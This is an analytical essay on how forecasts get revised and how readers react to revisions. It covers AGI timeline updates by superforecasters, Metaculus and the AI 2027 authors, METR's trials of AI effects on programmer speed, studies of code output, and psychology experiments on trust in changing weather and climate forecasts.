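| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Both professional groups moved towards expecting a larger impact, and the superforecasters moved twice as far. The averages combine movements in both directions, as net job figures do. Among participants, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 per cent lowered it by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. A rise in expected impact is consistent with expecting AGI earlier but doesn't imply it, because someone could expect AGI in the same year as before and think it will matter more.

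One short-range forecast suggests that the panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. Experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, and superforecasters said 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened.

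The options a survey offers can also influence the answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the panel's slow-progress scenario, which serves as a baseline, assumes contested developments, including what household robots will be able to do. Panellists who expect less progress than that have no scenario that fits their view.

### A public question with fixed rules

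Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, has been collecting forecasts since August 2020 on when someone will announce the first general AI system. Its rules are unusually concrete. A copy of the question on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market, lists four tests that one unified system must pass:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges, who can exchange text, images and audio with it, try to unmask it as a machine.
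- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable robot parts and written instructions.
- It answers at least 75 per cent of questions correctly in every subject of a large knowledge test, and 90 per cent on average.
- It solves at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The Ferrari test makes the date depend partly on robotics. AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers only non-physical work, years before any system passes all four tests.

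| Snapshot | Earliest quarter ends | Median | Latest quarter begins | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1,499 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | about 1,800 |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the second from the page of a related Metaculus question by Anthony (2020). The median date moved later by more than three years over about eight months.

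Forecast dates usually drift later as time passes without the event. Eight months had passed, so this drift may account for about eight months of the change, or a fifth. About 300 more people had also joined by October. If Metaculus weighted everyone equally, these newcomers could have caused the whole shift only by giving almost no chance to any date before mid-2033. That is implausible, so existing forecasters must have changed their forecasts too.

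Their reasons are harder to determine, because a crowd doesn't give a single explanation. The forecast for an easier Metaculus question, on "weak" general AI, has swung even more. The question's tests include the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to The Decoder, the crowd's forecast moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

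### The authors of "AI 2027" revise their dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI companies automate their programming and then their research. The group has since given dated forecasts, usually with reasons, so its series is the easiest to analyze. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also traces Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI back several years.

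| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| July to December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Lifland: faster progress than expected on maths and knowledge tests |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 | Both: early results from their own models |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: two versions of the finished model |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI can slow programmers down |
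| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | – |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster measured progress, and a lower bar for automating coding |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | New methods, and a new condition |

The early rows mix several definitions. One of Kokotajlo's forecasts was for when 99 per cent of fully remote jobs could be automated, and another, from November 2020, was for a "point of no return".

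Lifland revised his forecasts in 2025 more because of his model than because of the news. The group replaced that model in December. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) reported that the new version's date for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before that point. The group's own forecasts moved less than the model's output because Lifland had never fully trusted the old version. Its date for a "superhuman coder" was the end of 2028, while his own median was 2030.

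Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision shows that even the forecaster can find it hard to tell whether a new argument or new events changed a forecast. He said Lifland's modelling argument was his main reason for moving from 2027 to 2028, but added that he probably found it convincing because of events such as a slowdown in the gains from training models on ever more text.

Newspapers misread the series in a different way. The scenario's year, 2027, was its authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians were later because AGI could also come much later. Lifland and colleagues complain that several outlets compared the old mode with new medians, or with a model setting that reflected Lifland's views and not Kokotajlo's. Comparing mode with median makes Kokotajlo's forecast appear to have moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. His median had moved from 2028, so the mix-up added about a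 year to the apparent shift.

### What moved the April 2026 dates

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Two of the changes are large enough to estimate. Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time for the task length METR measures from 5.5 months to 4. He had also assumed that automating coding would require 80 per cent success on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

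In April 2026 the best model could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours. If a working year is about 2,000 hours, that length would have to double about 10.4 times to reach one year and about 12 times to reach three years.

| Doubling time | Tasks required | Months to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | three years | 66 |
| 4 months | three years | 48 |
| 5.5 months | one year | 57 |
| 4 months | one year | 42 |

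Together the two changes bring the forecast date forward by 24 months. The faster pace accounts for 16 to 18 of those months and the lower bar for 6 to 9, depending on which change comes first. The group's real model also lets AI speed up its own development, so its dates are earlier than the ones calculated here and moved by less, about a year and a half.

Only part of the faster pace reflects developments in 2026. New models had kept up a rapid trend, but METR had also released a new version of its measure, which made past progress look faster. Britain's economy similarly looked larger after statisticians revised its accounts. The lower bar is a judgement about what coding requires, prompted by a new model, and nobody had measured that requirement.

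Other forecasters moved their dates in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals who have published at least two AGI dates, so a change in who is forecasting can't affect the result. Most moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definitions varied and the forecasters influence one another. Lifland partly attributes one of his revisions to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

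The August edition changed the question being forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their dates now assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who expects regulation or a pause would therefore expect a later date than theirs, and this change alone could explain a small move between April and August.

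In the same edition, the authors added methods that don't rely on METR's task lengths. The simplest starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that they now work 2 times as fast with AI, and he thinks coding will be fully automated when the speedup reaches about 20 times. He expects the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, to double every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, ending around May 2028. If AI now makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the growth takes 33 months and the date moves a year later.

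## Estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed

Kokotajlo's August 2026 dates for automated coding depend partly on his estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers today. Researchers have tried to measure that speed-up in randomised trials for several years. These trials aren't forecasts, but newer ones replace older ones much as new editions of a forecast do, and the estimated effect in one series has changed sign.

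In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers did a more complex task. The nonprofit METR then ran two trials in which programmers did their own work. The table shows how AI changed the time a task took, so a minus sign means people were faster.

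| Trial | Programmers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, published 2023 | Freelancers | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Google, 2024 | 96 engineers | about −21% | wide |
| METR, February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same 16 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

### The trial that found a slowdown

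*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. The 16 participants had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Participants listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, participants could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

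Over 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, METR estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and found that S was +19 per cent. The raw averages gave +34 per cent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this with the participants' own advance estimates.

Nobody had predicted a slowdown:

| Who | Expected change in time | A one-hour task would take |
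|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The developers, beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The economists and machine-learning experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR paid them more for better predictions. The developers were good at judging which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their estimates and the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and still did after weeks of using the tools.

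Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, which suggests that experts on a large old project had less to gain. METR warned that the result might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

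### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results the following February. Much more had changed than the date:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first |
| Tasks | 246 | more than 800 |
| Projects | Large and mature | More varied, some small or new |
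| AI tools | Mostly Cursor | Newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |

An agent can work through a task by itself while the programmer does something else. Some developers said this made it hard to record how long a task had taken.

The minus signs in the results also caused confusion. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts that reported an "18% productivity boost". The figure is a reduction in the time taken by ten people, with an interval that includes zero. Finishing in 18 per cent less time means doing 22 per cent more work per hour (1 / 0.82), and taking 19 per cent more time means doing 16 per cent less.

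### Why the second trial probably understates the speed-up

By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which a trial like METR's requires for about half of their tasks. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

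Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to 2 hours each. This reduces the total from 100 hours to 84, a saving of 16 per cent. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial compares 80 hours with 80 hours and finds no effect.

The bias therefore makes the estimated speed-up too small, and refusals by the keenest users probably do the same. METR thinks the lower pay also made people less willing to give up AI. Unfinished work might lower the estimate too. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look quicker than it is.

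METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, but the lower bound applies only to time, not to the value of the work. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, and a task that AI makes ten times faster may be one that nobody would have thought worth doing before.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives an idea of how much selection could matter. The overall speed-up in METR's data is about 6 per cent, and the estimate rises to about 20 per cent under assumptions deliberately chosen to allow for a lot of selection.

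### What the ten returning developers can tell us

The returning developers are the best evidence that something changed, because new recruits can't explain a difference between two results for the same people. Their tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI in the first result and 18 per cent less time in the second, so the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31 per cent (0.82 / 1.19 = 0.69). Treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval of roughly 5 to 50 per cent for that fall. The change is fairly clear, even though the 18 per cent reduction on its own could be due to chance.

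However, the +19 per cent is the estimate for all 16 original developers. If AI had slowed the ten who came back less than the other six, part of the improvement would be due to who returned. METR has published the data from both trials, so other researchers can check this.

Even a perfect comparison of the same ten people couldn't show whether a change in their speed came from better models, new ways of working, months of extra practice or a different choice of tasks. It would also be weak evidence about other programmers. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including small and new ones, where the first trial's results suggested AI should help more, but their estimated speed-up was only 4 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that the two groups may not really differ.

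### Ways around the selection problem

Asking people is the cheapest alternative. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. They put that gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown at about that time. The survey respondents and the trial's developers were different people, mostly with different work, but the developers had also believed that AI made them faster.

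METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

Another option is to give everyone AI and vary the model, so that nobody has to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compares the two models with each other but not with working without AI. Everyone also worked on a single task with an easily measured goal, and AI probably does best on that kind of task.

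The largest trial of 2026 included a group without AI. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day experiment with staff of an IT company based in India. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one. Participants couldn't choose their tasks, and they learned which group they were in only when they first logged in, so they couldn't stay away to avoid working without AI.

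This removes the two main problems in METR's second trial, but other design choices affect the size of the result. The researchers dropped tasks that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt, which lowers the measured benefit of AI. They gave AI to all employees who don't write code, such as sales staff, and set their score without it to zero, which makes the measured benefit for them as large as possible. The outcome is the share of points earned in a fixed time, so it won't be directly comparable with METR's percentages.

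In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), Wittig and Mailach counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding tools. A typical study uses five. Time per task, the measure in METR's trials, also does not cover everything people use AI for. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31 per cent of respondents said the main value of a coding agent was speed on their usual tasks, and 30 per cent said it was help with unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies.

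### More code, but not much more software

Even an accurate figure for coding speed doesn't show how much more software people produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

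| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. The usual formula for combining AI output A with human effort H, if both count equally, is

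Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21 per cent. If A rises tenfold, Y rises by 26 per cent, and no amount of extra AI output can raise it further. When that 26 per cent passes through a second stage of the same kind, only 10 per cent is left. The equal weights are a simplification, but they show how a huge increase in code can become a small increase in releases.

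Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 companies. After a company adopted coding agents, its programmers produced 20 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more lines of code. The number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Code reviews took longer and more often led to corrections. The gains in code are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a company that adopted the tools, including people who didn't use them.

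Neither study is a randomised trial. A developer may start using AI at the beginning of a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching people with similar recent activity.

### From programming speed to forecasts

A forecaster has to choose which of these estimates to use. In an invented economy where programmers' work is worth 2 per cent of GDP and every programmer gets the gain that a study found, the effect on GDP is, to a first approximation, 2 per cent times the change in programmers' output.

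| Figure used | Change in programmers' output | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| METR, first trial | −16% | −0.3% |
| METR, returning developers | +22% | +0.4% |
| Releases on GitHub | +30% | +0.6% |
| Commits on GitHub | +180% | +3.6% |

The Congressional Budget Office's allowance for AI, covering all kinds of work, totals about 1 per cent of GDP over ten years. Depending on the estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed, its use in programming alone would either reduce output slightly or add more than three times that allowance.

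In the summer of 2025, Lifland moved his forecast date for AGI later, partly because of evidence that AI can slow programmers down. METR had published its first trial that July, measuring the tools of early 2025 on large, mature projects. The trial was therefore better evidence about how much AI was helping programmers then than about how much it would help AI companies a few years later.

Code counts can push a forecast the other way. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Assuming each line of code was as useful as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. On GitHub, agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by a factor of 8.4, but releases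 by only 20 per cent.

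## How people react when a forecast is revised

Most people who hear about a new forecast draw conclusions from the difference between the old number and the new one, without looking up the forecast's method or reference population. Psychologists have studied those conclusions in experiments, mostly with invented forecasts about the climate, natural hazards and the weather.

### Expecting the next revision to go the same way

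*Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015) reports five experiments on what people expect after an expert has changed a forecast once. In one of them, 62 students at the University of Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist. Half read that in 2000 she had predicted a sea-level rise of 20 cm by 2100, and that in 2013 she had raised this to 40 cm. The other half read that she had lowered her prediction from 60 cm to 40 cm. Both groups read that she "continues to gather information and improve her models", and guessed what she would predict in ten years.

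Her latest forecast was 40 cm in both versions. But the students who had seen it rise guessed that the next would be 50 cm, and those who had seen it fall guessed 37 cm. Hohle and Teigen call this the trend effect. They found it for probabilities as well as quantities, and among American adults as well as Norwegian students:

| Forecast | Participants | Latest forecast | Guess after a rise | Guess after a fall | Gap, in standard deviations | Implied λ |
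|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | 62 | 40 cm | 50 cm | 37 cm | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Chance of 3 °C warming (students) | 59 | 70% | 75% | 62% | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Same, from a scientist (Americans) | 120 | 70% | 77% | 64% | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Same, from a computer (Americans) | 123 | 70% | 69% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Grain harvest in Norway | 55 | 500 kg | 512 kg | 426 kg | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Chance of that harvest | 46 | 60% | 65% | 48% | 1.7 | 0.85 |

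The last column gives λ, the share of one revision that the next one repeats, as in the test for weak efficiency. If people expect a share λ, the two groups' guesses differ by 2λ times the original revision, so λ is that gap divided by twice the revision. For an efficient forecaster λ is zero, so the best guess was the latest forecast. Across the five experiments, only 2 to 22 per cent of each group gave that answer. The most common answer was to repeat the whole revision.

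Participants might have expected the trend to continue because they thought human experts change their minds too slowly. To check this, Hohle and Teigen told half of the American participants that the warming forecasts came from a computer model. The trend effect shrank but didn't disappear, and 68 per cent still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73 per cent when the forecasts came from a scientist.

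Guesses also depended on what participants already believed. When a sea-level forecast had been rising, the students expected it to rise another 10 cm, but when it had been falling, they expected it to fall only 3 cm. The pattern reversed for grain harvests, which they probably expected climate change to damage. They expected a rising harvest forecast to gain 12 kg and a falling one to lose 74 kg.

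Hohle and Teigen suggest that people may confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the world. If the sea itself had risen from 20 to 40 cm because ice was melting, it would be sensible to expect a further rise. They concede that participants may have used the old forecast simply because the questionnaire mentioned it. News reports often mention the old figure too, so this objection may matter less outside the laboratory.

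The trend had less influence on how worried people expected to be. In the last experiment, 210 Americans read about the earthquake risk in one or all of three invented cities. In one city the risk had risen from 20 to 35 per cent, and in another it had fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. People who read about only one city guessed that the next figure would be 40 per cent for the first and 36 per cent for the second, which would make the safer city the more dangerous one. But they gave similar worry ratings for both cities. Those who read about all three expected to worry less about the city where the risk was rising, because its risk was still the lowest.

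### How a revision affects opinions of the forecaster

In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2019) tested how robust the effect is. It persisted when participants first considered reasons for the revision, and when the two forecasts came from different experts. It disappeared when participants also saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent doesn't look like the start of a climb if the forecast before it was also 70. A reader who looks up one more past edition may therefore be less tempted to extrapolate.

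The same paper found that participants thought two forecasters who disagreed were closer to agreement if both revised their probabilities in the same direction than if they revised them in opposite directions. If the event happened, participants also judged a forecaster who had gone from 50 to 40 per cent to be less accurate than one who had said 40 per cent all along. The final forecasts were equally wrong, but the reviser seemed to have moved away from the truth.

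### When the expectation is right

Nordhaus found that official and professional forecasts often keep moving in the same direction, so extrapolating from a single revision is not always a mistake, as Hohle and Teigen treat it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's estimate for American inflation implies that each revision of the average forecast tends to be about 0.55 times the previous one, which is close to the average λ of 0.57 in the table above. The participants would therefore have been about right if they had been extrapolating from a survey average of inflation forecasts.

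However, they applied it to a single scientist. Individual economic forecasters tend to overreact, which makes their revisions more likely to reverse. Extrapolation would also have failed for Lifland and Kokotajlo's AI forecasts. Both moved their dates for AGI later several times in 2025, then earlier in April 2026.

The trend effect also seems much weaker when people predict an event rather than the next forecast. The best evidence comes from experiments on snow forecasts that were mainly about trust.

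### Being wrong costs more trust than changing

Weather forecasters sometimes delay an update because they fear a change will confuse the public. In October 2016, forecasters warned of historic winds in western Washington State. By late on the day before the storm, the danger was clearly receding, but they didn't immediately downgrade the forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the warning a gross exaggeration.

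Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether inconsistent forecasts reduce trust. University students advised schools whether to close on a Wednesday, using snow forecasts issued that Monday and Tuesday. They lost 2 points for closing a school, and 6 points for leaving it open if at least six inches of snow fell. Students could exchange their remaining points, above a minimum, for cash.

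After each decision, the students learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. Half of the main forecasts changed between Monday and Tuesday, and half of Tuesday's forecasts turned out to be wrong by two inches. Burgeno and Joslyn ran the experiment three times, adjusting the forecasts to make the comparison fairer:

| Experiment | Students | Trust lost if wrong (standard deviations) | Trust lost if changed (standard deviations) | Rating if changed and right | Rating if unchanged and wrong |
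|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

In every experiment, wrong forecasts reduced trust more than changed ones did. The last two columns show the choice forecasters often face between updating a forecast and keeping one that is probably out of date. Students gave higher ratings to forecasts that changed and were right than to forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong, although in the third experiment the difference was small enough to be chance. The case for updating is stronger in real life, because later weather forecasts are usually more accurate, whereas Burgeno and Joslyn made changed and unchanged forecasts equally likely to be right.

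The third experiment is the closest to a change of sign, because every revision crossed the six-inch line that decided whether a school should close. In the first two experiments, only half did. Revising the forecast reduced trust much more in the third experiment, as one would expect if people mind a revision more when it reverses the decision they should make. But the experiments used different students and slightly different forecasts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

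Students also seem to have taken a change in the forecast as a sign that it was uncertain. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed 23 per cent of schools if Monday's forecast had been different and 9 per cent if it had been the same.

These experiments found almost no trend effect. When a forecast had changed, only 4 to 12 per cent of the students' own estimates went beyond Tuesday's figure in the direction of the change. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised the average estimate by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by 0.13 inches at most. Unlike someone reading a forecast of jobs in 2032, the students were predicting the next day's snowfall and saw the outcome after every round, so they had good reason to rely on the latest forecast.

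### Telling people how uncertain a forecast is

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports a later experiment using lightly edited real forecasts from a snowstorm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. Each of 398 students made 130 decisions. Half saw only the expected snow depth, and the others also saw the probability of six inches or more.

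Trust again fell when forecasts were wrong. Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15 per cent. Surprisingly, each extra inch of change in the forecast between Monday and Tuesday lowered those odds by about 7 per cent, so students trusted forecasts slightly more when they changed.

This may be specific to the storm. Most of the changed forecasts went up, and in 72 per cent of those cases even more snow fell than the later forecast predicted. Students who expected the trend to continue would have been right, and may have given the forecasters credit for it. Also, fewer of the changes crossed the six-inch line than in the earlier experiments. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that people take a large change as a sign that the forecast is uncertain, so they are more forgiving when it turns out wrong.

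Adding the probability of heavy snow lowered the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20 per cent. Errors also reduced trust less, with each extra inch of error raising those odds by 13 per cent with the probability and 17 per cent without it. Decisions improved slightly too. Closing a school loses 2 points and staying open loses 6 if heavy snow falls, so closing is the better choice when the chance of heavy snow is above one in three. Students who saw the probability followed this rule more closely, even though nobody had told them the rule.

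*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial on COVID-19 vaccines, found no initial sign that admitting uncertainty makes people look less competent, which forecasters may worry about. Participants at first trusted a government representative equally whether the announcement sounded certain or uncertain. But after reading conflicting information, those who had seen the certain version trusted the representative less than those who had seen the uncertain one, by about a third of a standard deviation.

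Central banks can similarly choose to publish an inflation forecast as a single number or as a fan chart, which shows a range that widens into the future. In *Uncertainty Communication*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,600 people in Britain and found that single numbers held people's expectations in place slightly better at first. Forecast errors then loosened those expectations significantly, so the advantage of a single number may not last.

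People prefer forecasts whose uncertainty shrinks. In an experiment in *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015), participants trusted a climate expert more if a revised range was narrower than the previous one than if it was wider. This preference can lead people to trust the wrong forecasts. The IPCC narrowed its range for total sea-level rise in 2007 partly because it treated uncertainty differently, and widened its range for Antarctica in 2021 because it considered more possibilities.

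### What the experiments leave out

No published experiment seems to have tested a forecast that changes sign, from a gain to a loss or the reverse. In the studies above, the forecasts of sea levels, harvests and snowfall stay positive, and probabilities move between, say, 60 and 70 per cent. A change of sign might make readers extrapolate more, because it looks like a turning point, or less, because it makes the forecaster look unreliable. Most participants were students, and the revisions usually came from invented experts.

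No one seems to have tested how readers react when they learn that the forecaster changed the method. Hohle and Teigen came close in their study of scientists and computers, where they told participants that forecasts may change because of "improved models or changes in the factors affecting the climate". But every participant read the same sentence, and it didn't say which of the two had caused the revision. A direct test could show two groups the same pair of numbers, such as the World Economic Forum's −14 million and +78 million jobs, and tell only one group that the survey question and the number of workers covered had changed.

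The closest evidence is about scientists in general, and it is mixed. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers who criticise their own work and plan reforms gain credibility with the public. It also describes an earlier study in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that psychologists didn't already work that way. A publisher that announces a better method could get the same reaction, since readers also learn that the old figures came from a worse one.

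## What the cases share, and a procedure for reading a new edition

People tend to expect a forecast that has moved to keep moving the same way. Whether it does depends on why it moved, and the seven series moved for very different reasons.

| Series | What reversed | Target | What else changed | Bridge | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (World Economic Forum, 2023 to 2025) | −14m to +78m jobs | Moved from 2027 to 2030 | Question, respondents, workers covered | None | Unknown |
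| US budget (CBO, 2001 to 2011) | $5.6tn surplus to $6.2tn deficit | Fixed | New laws | Full | About 28% |
| British growth in 2023 (IMF, 2022 to 2023) | +0.3% to −0.6% to +0.4% | Fixed | Almost nothing | Reasons without amounts | Nearly all |
| Antarctica's effect on sea level (IPCC, 2007 to 2013) | −7 cm to +5 cm | Nearly fixed | Model of ice flow | Old scenario rerun with new methods | Most |
| Oil demand (IEA, 2024 to 2025) | Peak by 2030 to growth until 2050 | Fixed | Scenario | None, but the old scenario continued | At most half |
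| Date of AGI (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 to 2026) | Moved later, then earlier | Same event | Model, bar for automating coding | Reasons, a few with amounts | Part |
| AI and programmers' time (METR, 2025 to 2026) | 19% more time to 18% less | Later tools and tasks | Projects, pay, who took part | None, but separate results for returning developers | Unclear |

Most entries in the last column are judgements. Only the budget entry rests on a published figure, and correcting CBO's accounting for the falling cost of the 2008 bank rescue would raise that figure from 28 to about 30 per cent.

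### Why a change of sign can mean different things

Zero has no special importance in a net figure. The IMF cut its forecast for Britain by 0.9 percentage points, from +0.3 to −0.6 per cent. A cut from 3.3 to 2.4 per cent would have been just as large but made much smaller headlines.

A net figure near zero can also hide disagreement. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) describes a chart by Mark Rayner, a lead author of the 2025 jobs report, with two axes. One shows the balance between employers who expect an occupation to grow and those who expect it to shrink, and the other shows the share who expect no change. Car, van and motorcycle drivers are in the middle of the first axis because almost as many employers expect growth as decline. An occupation that every employer expected to stay the same would be there too, but the second axis would separate the two.

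Two editions of a conditional projection can give different numbers and both be right. CBO's baseline has to move whenever Congress changes the law, so a reader should first ask whether the condition changed. The answer can depend on which earlier edition the reader starts from. In early 2002 CBO attributed 60 per cent of the fall in the ten-year surplus since January 2001 to new laws. But it attributed the $1.8 trillion of that fall that had come since August 2001 in roughly equal parts to legislation, the economy and technical changes. Congress had passed the big tax cut in June, so anyone who compared only the two latest editions would have missed it.

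When scientists improve a model, their estimate can change sign even though nothing in the world has changed. The IPCC's newer models of Antarctic ice flow count as real new information because Antarctica has raised sea level since the early 1990s. A new model that hasn't been checked against observations deserves less credit, and nobody can yet check the dates from Lifland and Kokotajlo's replacement model.

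A changed question is the hardest case, because both answers may be correct and still not be comparable. AI Impacts used its two ways of asking in the same survey, which is the only reason it knows that they give dates 17 years apart.

### The procedure

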